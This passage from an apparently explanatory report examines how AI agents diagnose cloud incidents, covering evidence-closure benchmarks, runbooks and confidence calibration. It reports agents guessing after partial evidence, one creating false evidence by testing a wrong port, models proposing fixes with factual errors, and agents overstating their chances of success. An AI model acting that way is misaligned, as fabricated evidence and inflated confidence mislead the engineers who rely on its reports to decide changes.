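| OnlineBoutique: correct | 87 | 67 | 45 |
| OnlineBoutique: closed | 59 | 18 | 29 |
| TrainTicket: correct | 88 | 89 | 0 |
| TrainTicket: closed | 60 | 24 | 2 |

The gap is widest for medium faults on TrainTicket, where GPT-5 diagnosed 89% of cases correctly and closed 24%. TrainTicket's hard faults slow the system down while pods and services still look healthy, and no model diagnosed more than 29% of them correctly.

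### Where the investigations stopped

Wang and colleagues checked whether closure was low because the formulas were too narrow. They read 100 randomly chosen investigations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that had ended in a correct diagnosis without closure. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without looking up the configuration or component behind it. In another 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent had guessed. In the remaining five, the agent had established the cause through valid evidence that the formula didn't list.

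Counting those five as closed would raise closure rates by less than two percentage points. The sample is small, so the true share of valid but unlisted evidence could be as high as about 11%. Even then, GPT-5's closure rate on OnlineBoutique would rise by less than four points. A bigger weakness is that the benchmark's designers also did the audit, so they applied their own idea of a complete investigation.

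Three cases show what agents left out:

- **A label.** The shipping service had no endpoints, and its selector required "app=shipping_service". The agent correctly reported a mismatch without looking at the pods, whose label was "app=shippingservice".
- **A port.** TrainTicket's login service couldn't reach its database at port 34001. The agent confirmed that the connection failed and correctly blamed the port, but never looked up which port the database used. It was 3306.
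- **The code.** The slowest tenth of requests to the product catalogue went from taking at least 2 milliseconds to at least 4,004. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause.

The same gap appears in work on data pipelines, the programs that turn raw records into reports. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) describes a revenue dashboard that shows $124 million instead of $127 million because an upstream table applies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents correctly identify that table as the cause. One inspects the rates and payments and traces how they feed into the total, while the other guesses after reading only the dashboard figure and a log.

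Kwok and colleagues tested seven proprietary models, which found the right cause 48% of the time on average. For the average model, 18% of correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the accepted evidence path. Requiring at least half of the path is looser than requiring closure, which may partly explain why this share is lower than GPT-5's. But the scoring accepts only one path per case, so it can also penalise an agent that found the cause by another valid route.

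### If the answer is right, why demand the rest?

An engineer who gets the right diagnosis after five queries may see little point in a sixth. The revealing log messages in the audit usually led to the right cause. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can find a fault by ruling out the alternatives and still score 0 for closure. Elimination is a sound method, and Google's engineers used it to rule out the missing index in the App Engine case. The benchmark also didn't require agents to prove their diagnoses, so GPT-5 could be called efficient for stopping when it did.

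Wang and colleagues reply that a repair has to target the faulty part, so someone must verify that part first. The port case supports them, because the agent can't fix the configuration without knowing what should replace 34001. Guessing 3306, the usual port for this type of database, would have worked here but failed on a database set up differently. The code case is even clearer, since an agent can't remove a pause it hasn't found.

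There is also a more general reason. During an incident, nobody knows yet whether the diagnosis is right, and closure turns out to be informative about that. The published shares make it possible to calculate how often a diagnosis was correct with and without complete evidence:

| Model and application | Correct when closed | Correct when not closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
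| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 88% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

Much of this difference comes from the difficulty of the faults. GPT-5 diagnosed none of TrainTicket's hard faults and closed almost none of them, which lowers its accuracy on the cases it didn't close. For medium faults alone, its figures imply that it was right at least 85% of the time even when it hadn't closed the case, so missing evidence was only a weak sign of a wrong diagnosis. But an engineer can't tell during an incident whether a fault is medium or hard, so the overall figures are closer to the engineer's situation.

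The value of closure therefore depends on the change. In the earlier calculation, deleting a volume that the shop could restore was worthwhile above 67% certainty. If every correct diagnosis led to the right fix, only GPT-5's closed diagnoses on OnlineBoutique would pass that threshold. Both its closed and unclosed diagnoses would justify the rollback, which has a threshold of 9%, so waiting for closure would only prolong the slowdown. Neither would justify the permanent deletion, which has a threshold of 99.7%.

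The model could often have found the missing facts. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 again with a limit of 50 queries, first in the simple loop and then inside Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. On TrainTicket, Codex raised closure from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%. It made about seven more queries per case and used 58% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On OnlineBoutique, it raised closure from 68% to 83% and accuracy from 81% to 86%, but used more than twice as many tokens. They tested runbooks with other models and found a smaller average effect on closure.

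Training may also help. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on investigations that were both correct and supported by evidence. Its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that were supported by evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%.

A company can't copy the closure score directly, because each formula was written for a fault whose cause was already known. It could instead set evidence requirements for the cause an agent proposes. If the agent reports a selector mismatch, software could require the selector and the pods' labels, and reject the report if the two match. This would be stricter than the ARGUS gate, but it would work only for causes that had written requirements.

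Like the ARGUS gate, closure covers only the diagnosis. In the currency case, complete evidence shows that the selector and the labels differ, but not which of them to change. Someone may have added "env=production" to the selector to keep test pods from receiving customers' requests. In that case, removing it would restore the service but also end that protection. Before recommending a change, the agent would need to know why the selector requires that label, and no milestone covers this.

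### Complete evidence and a wrong diagnosis

A milestone counts as soon as the fact appears in a tool's output, even if the model never uses it. On TrainTicket's hard faults, Qwen3-235B had all the required evidence in 43% of cases but diagnosed only 6% of cases correctly. In at least 37% of cases, therefore, it had all the evidence and still gave a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues read a selection of failed investigations to see what went wrong. Some agents blamed the service that had logged a database error when the fault was in the database. Others treated an empty list of endpoints as an absence of evidence, although it was the main symptom. In another kind of error, an agent created false evidence by testing a connection on the wrong port and treating the resulting failure as part of the incident.

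Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on a larger scale in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave six open models alerts drawn from logs, metrics and traces, along with a map of how the system's components depend on each other. In some runs the model could explore the map with tools, and in others it received everything at once. Across 48,000 runs, the models had to rank three possible causes for each of 300 faults in two test systems.

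The best model, Qwen 3 32B, had the right component and fault type among its three answers in at most 36% of runs on one system and 9% on the other. Random guessing would have been right in 6% and 0.4% of runs.

Riddell and colleagues identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Some concern how the agent investigates, such as repeating steps. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom. The rest are general, including made-up evidence and conclusions that contradict each other. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 look for these failures in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its annotations and reported close agreement.

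Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

- The model fixed on one explanation early and neglected the alternatives.
- It repeated itself without making progress.
- It picked evidence arbitrarily.
- It kept a belief that later evidence contradicted.

Each of the four failures was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of runs with a correct answer. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the errors, since a difficult fault could lead to both. But an agent could commit any of the four after retrieving every required fact, so a check for closure would miss it.

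"Evidential insufficiency", where a claim rests on weak or unspecific evidence, went with slightly more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the demand for three causes, which often led a model to add two poorly supported causes to a confident first answer. Their results therefore don't settle how well weak evidence predicts a wrong diagnosis. They still recommend checking the evidence behind each proposed cause before ranking it.

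They also found that more evidence can make a diagnosis worse. The models often did better without traces, because the trace alerts were numerous and noisy and drew attention away from rarer signals. But without metrics, they were usually 7 to 15 points less accurate at locating the fault, and without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming its type. Requiring all three for every diagnosis could have lowered these models' accuracy. All six models are fairly old, and the smallest has only three billion parameters, so a current model might handle the traces better.

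### Diagnosing from an incident report alone

*CloudIR-Bench* tests models without letting them collect any evidence themselves. Its 950 reports describe real incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The researchers removed sentences that revealed the cause or the fix, then gave each model the title and a condensed summary of the incident and asked it for the cause and the fix.

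Three models proposed 375 root causes and 375 fixes, which were checked by hand. The models got 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the fixes right, but even these answers usually lacked detail. Only seven causes and eight fixes precisely matched the engineers' accounts.

These scores aren't comparable with those from Cloud-OpsBench, where the agents had tools and a list of possible answers. Many of the summaries probably don't contain enough information to identify the cause. The three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) are also no longer current.

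The models seldom declined to answer, which is more worrying. They did so for 16 of the 375 causes and six of the 375 fixes, or 3% of all answers. GPT-4.1 proposed a fix every time, and 51 of its 76 wrong fixes contained factual errors, such as steps unrelated to the incident. The six cyber security agencies advise that agents stop when they are uncertain, but these results suggest that they may not.

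## Runbooks as evidence: what agents gain from written procedures

An agent that knows a fault's symptoms but not its cause may still find a runbook for that kind of alert. The runbook's remedy suited an earlier problem, and only telemetry from the current incident can show whether it suits this one. The runbook's value as evidence therefore depends on what the agent checks before following it.

### The same alert with a different cause

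Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied 653 incidents from one year at a Microsoft email service. They note that incidents with the same type of alert have similar symptoms but can have different root causes. In 163 incidents (25%), the cause belonged to a new category, so no guide for it existed. An agent that always trusted the nearest guide would have been wrong about the cause in at least a quarter of incidents. That error rate might be acceptable for the checkout rollback, which needs only a 9% chance of being right, but not for a permanent deletion.

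The study also gives a reason to look at past fixes. Of the incidents that recurred, 94% did so within 20 days, so a fix that worked last week is probably better evidence than one that worked last year.

A good runbook has the agent rule out other causes before it changes anything. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one for drops in the availability of a large Microsoft service. The engineer first looks up the most common error in the logs and compares it with known issues. If the error is new, the engineer checks for a recent deployment, lists the code it changed, and looks at where the error arose. The guide recommends a rollback only if the error came from a recently changed file. Otherwise, the engineer checks whether the availability of a service it relies on fell at the same time and, if so, passes the incident to that service's team.

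About 73% of the incidents handled with this guide ended at that last comparison, so a rollback based on the alert alone could have been right in at most 27% of them. The shop's runbook recommends a rollback whenever checkout slows down after a push, which is a much weaker condition.

### Procedures and past cases in Cloud-OpsBench

Wang and colleagues also used Cloud-OpsBench to test whether written guidance improves diagnosis. They split the cases for each root cause roughly in half, collected GPT-5's successful investigations from one half, and used them to help three other models with the other half.

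One form of help was a standard operating procedure (SOP), which condensed past investigations into runbook-style guidance for a category of fault, with branches for different findings. The other was in-context learning (ICL), which gave the agent three complete past investigations with similar reported symptoms. Neither method used the true cause to choose the guidance. The table shows the percentage of cases each model diagnosed correctly and the percentage it closed.

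| Model and application | No help: correct / closed | SOP: correct / closed | ICL: correct / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OnlineBoutique | 76 / 64 | 82 / 70 | 83 / 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OnlineBoutique | 65 / 60 | 67 / 64 | 74 / 69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 70 / 61 | 63 / 57 | 79 / 79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TrainTicket | 63 / 50 | 61 / 48 | 55 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TrainTicket | 53 / 30 | 61 / 39 | 58 / 48 |
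| Qwen3.5-27B, TrainTicket | 58 / 41 | 59 / 38 | 54 / 42 |

Written procedures clearly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash on OnlineBoutique and Gemini 2.5 Flash on TrainTicket, but made Qwen3.5-27B worse on OnlineBoutique. Averaged over the three models, they changed accuracy by less than three points on either application. With roughly 377 test cases in all, that difference could be due to chance. Past cases helped much more than procedures on OnlineBoutique, raising average accuracy from 70% to 79% and closure from 62% to 75%. On TrainTicket, they raised closure from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%.

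Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is choosing relevant guidance before anyone knows the cause. A past case with the same symptoms may have had a different cause, so it can omit checks the current incident needs. A procedure covers more possibilities, but the agent still has to work out which branch applies.

The agents' queries fit this explanation. With procedures, the share of queries that returned required evidence fell for every model on both applications. For Qwen3.5-27B on TrainTicket, it fell from 55% to 30%. The procedures probably led agents to run checks from branches that did not apply.

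The guidance may also have been less useful because it came from GPT-5. That model often missed a required fact even when its diagnosis was correct, and the procedures may have included the same shortcuts. GPT-5 also diagnosed none of TrainTicket's hard faults, so it had no successful investigations of them to provide as examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had diagnosed 22% of those faults without help, and its accuracy on TrainTicket fell by eight points when it received past cases. Examples of more familiar faults may have misled it, although Wang and colleagues don't report the hard cases separately for this experiment. Runbooks written by experienced engineers could produce different results.

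### Turning a procedure into code

An agent can also read a procedure and fail to follow it. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model convert each procedure into a program. The system finds the procedures whose names best match the fault, generates the code and runs it from start to finish, so the agent can't stop halfway through. It then compares the output with past incidents to identify a likely type of fault, and may look for a more specific procedure. For example, it might start with a procedure for general network problems and then move to one for a broken connection between two parts of the network. Another agent judges whether the investigation has found the cause.

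Pei and colleagues tested the system on 90 injected faults of nine types in OnlineBoutique. It scored 64.0 out of 100, compared with 35.5 for an ordinary agent using the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. The score averages how well the system identified a fault's location and its type. The system could name up to three causes and lost a small amount for each wrong one, so 64.0 is not the percentage of faults it diagnosed correctly.

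Most of the improvement seems to come from the procedures. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system scored 54.1 with the procedures and 15.4 without them. It scored 27.5 when it had the procedures but not the instructions for using them. These effects are far larger than those in Cloud-OpsBench, perhaps because the older models needed more guidance and had only nine types of fault to distinguish. Current models may gain less from written procedures.

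If no existing procedure matches, the system has a language model write a new one. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their example, for input and output errors, was imprecise, but they consider its general direction correct. Such a procedure may be a reasonable plan for an investigation, but it provides no evidence that a remedy works because nobody has yet fixed a fault with it. It should not count as a runbook in an evidence label like the one in ARGUS, which rises when runbooks contribute to the prompt.

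### Collecting the same evidence for every alert of a type

RCACopilot, a system Chen and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses written procedures mainly to decide which evidence to collect. For each type of alert, engineers build a handler, a decision tree that runs a query and uses the result to choose the next step. A handler can narrow its search from a large group of servers to one machine. It suggests a fix if the engineers have included one for that situation, and otherwise gives the on-call engineer only the diagnostic data.

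In one incident, an alert reported failed connections to a mail server, and the logs contained the error "No such host is known". Neither explained the failure. The handler also collected the number of open network sockets, the endpoints that programs use to communicate. The machine had run out of one type of socket, and a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276 in use. An agent choosing its own queries might have stopped investigating after reading the log message, as many agents did in Cloud-OpsBench.

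A language model then summarises the data, compares the incident with similar past ones, and either picks a cause category or marks the incident as unseen. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong answers and missed causes. The model scored 0.766 when every incident counted equally but 0.533 when every category counted equally, so it was worse at recognising rare causes than common ones.

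The model scored about half as much, 0.379, when it had only the alert's details. But more information did not always help, as Riddell and colleagues also found. The model scored 0.689 with the full diagnostic data, but only 0.440 when the researchers added the alert's details and the raw output of the handler's actions.

More than 30 Microsoft teams had used the data-collection part over four years, and one team had 213 active handlers. Unlike the ARGUS gate, a handler collects the evidence itself, but engineers have to anticipate the type of alert and keep the handler up to date. The F1 scores cover only the diagnosis, so they don't show how often the suggested fixes worked.

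### How reliable the guides are

*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 runbooks, which the company calls troubleshooting guides. In an internal study, missing information accounted for 32% of user complaints about the guides, broken links for 13% and incorrect instructions for 11%.

Mao and colleagues had researchers and engineers read 92 frequently used guides line by line. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the problems they found, often because a guide gave a condition that nobody could measure or did not describe an action. Another 27% concerned database queries, and 20% concerned data, such as inputs with no stated source. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation.

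These figures are shares of complaints and problems, so they don't show what proportion of guides is incomplete or out of date. But the weaknesses are long-standing. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied more than 4,000 guides, described them as "often incomplete" but also found that they substantially reduced the work of resolving incidents.

The most common fault in the database queries was a fixed value, such as a time range, where the engineer should enter one from the current incident. This is particularly risky with an agent because, if it runs such a query unchanged, it may retrieve real logs from the wrong day and cite them as evidence. The query would succeed, and a check that only looked for log data would accept the result.

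Agents can follow guides well once people have repaired them. Mao and colleagues' system, StepFly, converts a guide into a map of its steps and prepares its queries in advance, so the model only has to fill in the values. Experienced engineers first revised all 15 guides in the test. With GPT-4.1, StepFly then followed the right path to the right conclusion in 94% of runs on 80 real incidents, compared with 71% for an ordinary agent. The 94% doesn't measure how often a recommended fix works, because StepFly mostly reads data and engineers review its conclusions before changing anything.

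FixItFlow uses a model to write guides from past incidents and requires each command to match, character for character, something an engineer wrote at the time. The match shows where a command came from, but the command may still have been wrong or may not suit the next incident. Of 26 engineers who rated the guides, 42% gave a positive rating for factual accuracy and 23% for completeness.

Another approach is to update a runbook after every incident. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent at Amazon that compares its first assessment of a ticket with how engineers resolved it, then suggests runbook changes for engineers to review. The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks, but the agent suggested changes only in the second half. During that half, the weekly average time to resolve an automated alert ranged from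 about one to nine days, with no clear trend. The study also had no comparison group, so the benefit remains unproven.

These updates can also record the wrong lesson. If a rollback ended a slowdown only because it restarted the servers, the agent might still update the runbook to recommend a rollback. The reviewing engineer would need to ask why the fix had worked.

### When a runbook step should count

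According to *TSG Suggester* (2026), a troubleshooting guide contains the symptoms that identify a failure, queries that confirm it, steps that resolve it, and a person or team to contact if those steps don't work. For an agent that recommends changes, a step also needs a recent review, a test of success and a way back. The shop could rewrite its rollback step like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

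| Condition | What the checkout runbook could require |
|---|---|
| The current problem matches | The slowest 1% of requests have taken over one second for five minutes; servers slowed in the order they received the new file; the database's own query times are normal |
| The step is current | An engineer has reviewed it since the last change to the database or the number of servers |
| Success is measurable | The slowest 1% of requests return to about half a second within ten minutes, and failed logins do not rise |
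| There is a way back | Restore the newer file if logins fail, and call the database team |

A runbook's entry conditions let the agent check telemetry to see whether the old remedy suits the new problem. They need numbers, because an agent can interpret "if checkout is slow" in many ways. They should also rule out other likely explanations, as the Microsoft guide does before it recommends a rollback.

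The shop's step would fail the review condition, because the database had moved that morning. The agent could still investigate the rollback, but it shouldn't cite the runbook as evidence that the change is safe. The same conditions would suit pre-approved standard changes.

A runbook's success test and rollback steps matter after the change. Without the test, an agent may mistake a brief recovery for a lasting fix. The rollback steps limit the harm if the runbook doesn't fit the incident.

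No company could bring 50,000 guides up to this standard quickly, and not every step needs it. An outdated step that only reads data can do little damage, as long as the agent checks that the result belongs to the current incident. Restarting a server that stores no data may be worthwhile even if the agent is unsure that the guide fits the incident. Teams could start with the steps that delete data or affect shared systems, and use software to compare the date of each step's last review with the record of changes to the systems it affects.

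## PACE-LM: when a model's confidence can count

The checkout agent is 90% confident in its rollback, but no requirement in a runbook or an evidence gate gives that number any weight. Senja and colleagues dropped the agent's stated confidence from ARGUS and computed a label by rule instead. A company can judge whether the number deserves weight by counting how often the agent has been right when it stated 90%. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois built a method called PACE-LM to produce trustworthy confidence estimates for cloud incidents. Others have since tested whether newer agents can judge their own success.

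### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and a model can be good at either without being good at the other.

Suppose a company has a record of 200 recommendations from one agent. The agent stated a confidence of 0.9 for 100 of them, and 70 were right. It stated 0.6 for the other 100, and 50 were right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

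ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the fraction of those answers that were correct, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.2 and 0.1, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The agent was right 60% of the time overall. An engineer who sees a stated confidence of 0.9 should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the agent is right from 60% to only 70%.

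*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures discrimination with the AUROC, the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The table compares the agent with two alternatives. It counts ties as half in the AUROC and gives the Brier score in its original form, where lower is better.

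| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as recorded | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.255 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 or 0.5, after correction | 0 | 0.60 | 0.230 |

A model that always states a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't sort good advice from bad. The last row shows that a company can repair calibration by reading every 0.9 as 0.7 and every 0.6 as 0.5. This leaves the AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order.

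The corrected numbers affect a decision only if they fall on different sides of the action's threshold. The recoverable deletion in the earlier calculation needed 67% certainty. Without the model's confidence, the company would estimate 60% for every such deletion and make none. With the corrected numbers, it would make the deletions at 70% and skip those at 50%. The thresholds for the rollback (9%) and the permanent deletion (99.7%) don't fall between 50% and 70%, so the corrected numbers wouldn't change those decisions.

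Acting on uncorrected confidence scores can be harmful. If a failed change would do four times as much harm as a successful one would do good, the agent needs to be at least 80% certain before recommending it. A stated confidence of 0.9 appears to meet that threshold, but at the true rate of 70%, the company would lose an average of half the benefit of a successful change each time it acted.

### How PACE-LM scores a diagnosis

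In 2023, language models misidentified the cause of most cloud incidents, and engineers could not easily tell when they were wrong. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 named the right cause 43% of the time when given similar past incidents, compared with 22–31% for two older models. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an attempted operating system upgrade. GPT-4 blamed outdated firmware and advised upgrading it, which would not have helped because the real fault lay in how the operating system assigned processors to groups.

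PACE-LM attaches a confidence score to such a diagnosis. It reads only the incident description and the proposed cause, so it works even if the diagnosing model's internal probabilities are hidden. It has four steps:

1. It searches past incidents for those whose descriptions most resemble the new one. It collects as many as fit within a length limit, about 15 on average, along with their confirmed causes.
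2. GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, but not the proposed cause. It writes several analyses and then answers yes or no, repeatedly, to whether it has enough information to work out the cause. The share of yes answers is the sufficiency score.
3. GPT-4 then reads the proposed cause as well. It rates whether the cause is truthful, whether past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to guide an engineer. The average rating is the plausibility score.
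4. Using incidents whose causes are known, the method finds the conversion from the two scores to a confidence that gives the lowest ECE.

The written analyses were necessary. When GPT-4 answered the sufficiency question directly, it gave most incidents low scores, however much relevant history it had.

Zhang and colleagues used 98,308 incidents as the searchable history, 2,000 to fit the conversion and 3,000 to test it. (Their stated total of 121,308 is 18,000 more than the sum of these parts.) The table shows the ECE for three of the five diagnosing systems they tested, with parts of the method removed.

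| Diagnosing model | Plausibility only, not fitted | Plausibility only, fitted | Both scores, not fitted | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.355 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.053 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.072 |

*LM-PACE* (2024), the published version, reports in its abstract that the method cut ECE to 31% of its level under direct prompting, on a dataset of more than 100,000 Microsoft incidents. The percentage matches the GPT-4 row (0.082 / 0.261). But most of those incidents served as history, and the test in the earlier paper covered 3,000.

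In all five systems, adding the sufficiency score reduced ECE more than fitting did. This may be because it helps to ask whether the evidence is adequate before asking whether an answer is plausible. Lower scores alone could also explain it. Most of the proposed causes were wrong, so anything that lowered the scores would have reduced ECE, even if it lowered them equally for right and wrong causes. A program that gave every GPT-4 diagnosis a confidence of 43% would have had an ECE of about zero, even though its scores couldn't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. An AUROC would distinguish the two explanations, but PACE-LM doesn't report one.

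There is some indirect evidence that PACE-LM's confidence scores separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Human raters compared GPT-4's proposed causes with the real ones in cases where PACE-LM's confidence was 80–100%, and rated 86% of them clearly or very similar. That is twice GPT-4's overall success rate, although the raters and the main test used different standards. The scores' usefulness to an engineer would depend on how many diagnoses score that high.

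The main test also used GPT-4 to mark the answers by comparing each proposed cause with the confirmed one, with a cut-off chosen to agree with human ratings. For the GPT-4 diagnoses, the same model proposed, scored and marked each cause, so a mistake it made consistently could have gone unnoticed.

All of these models are now obsolete, and they worked from an incident's description without querying any telemetry. PACE-LM's error figures don't carry over to an agent that runs 20 queries before it answers. PACE-LM also estimated confidence only in the diagnosis, not in whether a change would work or do harm.

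### Agents judging their own success

So far, few studies have directly tested model confidence on operations work. In the Wi-Fi study by Henry and colleagues, self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.57. Most of the reports were identical, so no lookup table could separate them.

The most detailed recent test comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks and asked a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. In one version, the second agent saw only the task and the existing code. In another, it reviewed the finished work. In a third, it had to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

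| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE after review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted far more success than they achieved. Their confidence estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before work began than after they had seen the finished work. With 100 tasks per model, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but all three models showed the same pattern.

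Looking for bugs sometimes uncovered a real problem. In one task, a reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking addition to a list of fields and gave the fix an 85% chance of working. The version told to look for bugs found that a later function would leave the new field out of the output and gave it 25%, and the fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures. Kaddour and colleagues then corrected the model's ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method, which reduced the ECE to 0.01. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates can convey little beyond the model's average success rate, so the corrected agent is close to the one that always states 0.6.

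The agents also became less confident as they worked, but the drop had little relation to whether they succeeded. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate had fallen from 58% to 17%. Across the models, estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within about five points of each other.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to self-reports. It found overconfidence in all three prompting methods it examined, but describes the scores as useful for ranking tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late, which is when an operations agent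 would recommend a change.

Even if an agent's confidence is accurate for each step, it doesn't determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent takes five steps and is right 90% of the time on each. The chance that all five are right is 90% if its errors always occur together, 59% if they are independent, and 50% if they never occur together. An agent's confidence in each query therefore doesn't establish how confident it should be in the final recommendation.

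A company could also train a model to estimate its chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent when its confidence at each step matches the eventual result, and reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of that result. The agent learns from repeated attempts at the same task with known results, which a company can run on a test cluster but not during a live outage.

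### Agreement between runs and between models

How often a model repeats a diagnosis can serve as a measure of its confidence. Henry and colleagues tested this on 104 Wi-Fi cases, each with a real failure. A single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the failure in 21% of cases. A majority vote over nine candidate diagnoses, three from each of three runs, missed it in 50%. In three cases, all nine candidate diagnoses were that nothing was wrong, so even unanimous agreement did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

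Part of this may be due to the prompts, because in one of the three runs the model was told to prefer abstaining if it couldn't prove a cause. The cases also included no healthy connections, so caution could only lower a system's score, and a system that reported a failure every time would have missed none of the failures.

Adding Llama 3.3 70B as an independent second opinion left the miss rate at 50%. The score for identifying the relevant packets rose from 0.845 to 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match, when another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read all the candidates together with the recorded traffic and any notes from human experts. Sonnet and Opus had helped write the reference answers, which probably inflates the higher score. Still, a judge with access to the raw data can check a diagnosis against it, which voting doesn't allow.

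Agreement between models was also misleading in the coding study. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they had to look for problems, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A different model's lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave lower estimates for Gemini's work than for its own, but its AUROC for Gemini's work was 0.39, which is worse than chance (0.5).

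### Confidence from the investigation record

A company can also estimate confidence from how the agent worked. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reduces a whole run to 48 measurements, such as the number of steps and how the agent's certainty changes between them, and uses a simple statistical model to convert these into a chance of success. It measures certainty using the probabilities the language model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) looks for information about the chance of success in the language model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while writing. A company that rents a model over the internet may not have access to these probabilities or internal representations.

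It does have the agent's queries and their results. The 5,000 investigations in *Beyond Fault Localization* suggest how a confidence score could use them, though the paper doesn't test one. Successful agents used each result to choose the next query and pursued a wider range of questions. Failed ones drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. One agent reached the faulty service after 37 steps but never inspected its metrics, then went back to the service showing the symptom and blamed that instead. Software could have flagged the uninspected metrics before anyone acted on the diagnosis.

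The Cloud-OpsBench results allow a rough estimate of how informative such a record can be. Suppose a GPT-5 diagnosis gets high confidence if the agent collected all the required evidence and low confidence otherwise. The published shares imply an AUROC of about 0.70 on the web shop and 0.76 on the booking system. That is much better than the self-reports did in the Wi-Fi and coding studies, but the tasks were different and the evidence requirements were written for known causes.

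### Ignoring confidence

Henry and colleagues conclude that nobody should base any decision on self-reported confidence. A company that follows this advice doesn't have to worry about new kinds of fault or about a replacement model that reports confidence differently. It also loses very little information, because self-reported confidence has an AUROC of only 0.57.

Anyone who ignores an agent's stated confidence still needs an estimate of how often the agent is right to compare a change with an action threshold. That estimate has to come from the agent's overall record on similar changes or from the evidence it collected. Ignoring confidence would also discard more useful information if training produced agents that could reliably recognise their own failures.

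### Using it only to stop or escalate

The one-way rule that several ARGUS users proposed can be applied to a model's confidence. Low confidence is then a reason to stop a change or send it to a person, but high confidence doesn't authorise anything. This prevents an overconfident model from approving a deletion by stating a confidence of 0.99.

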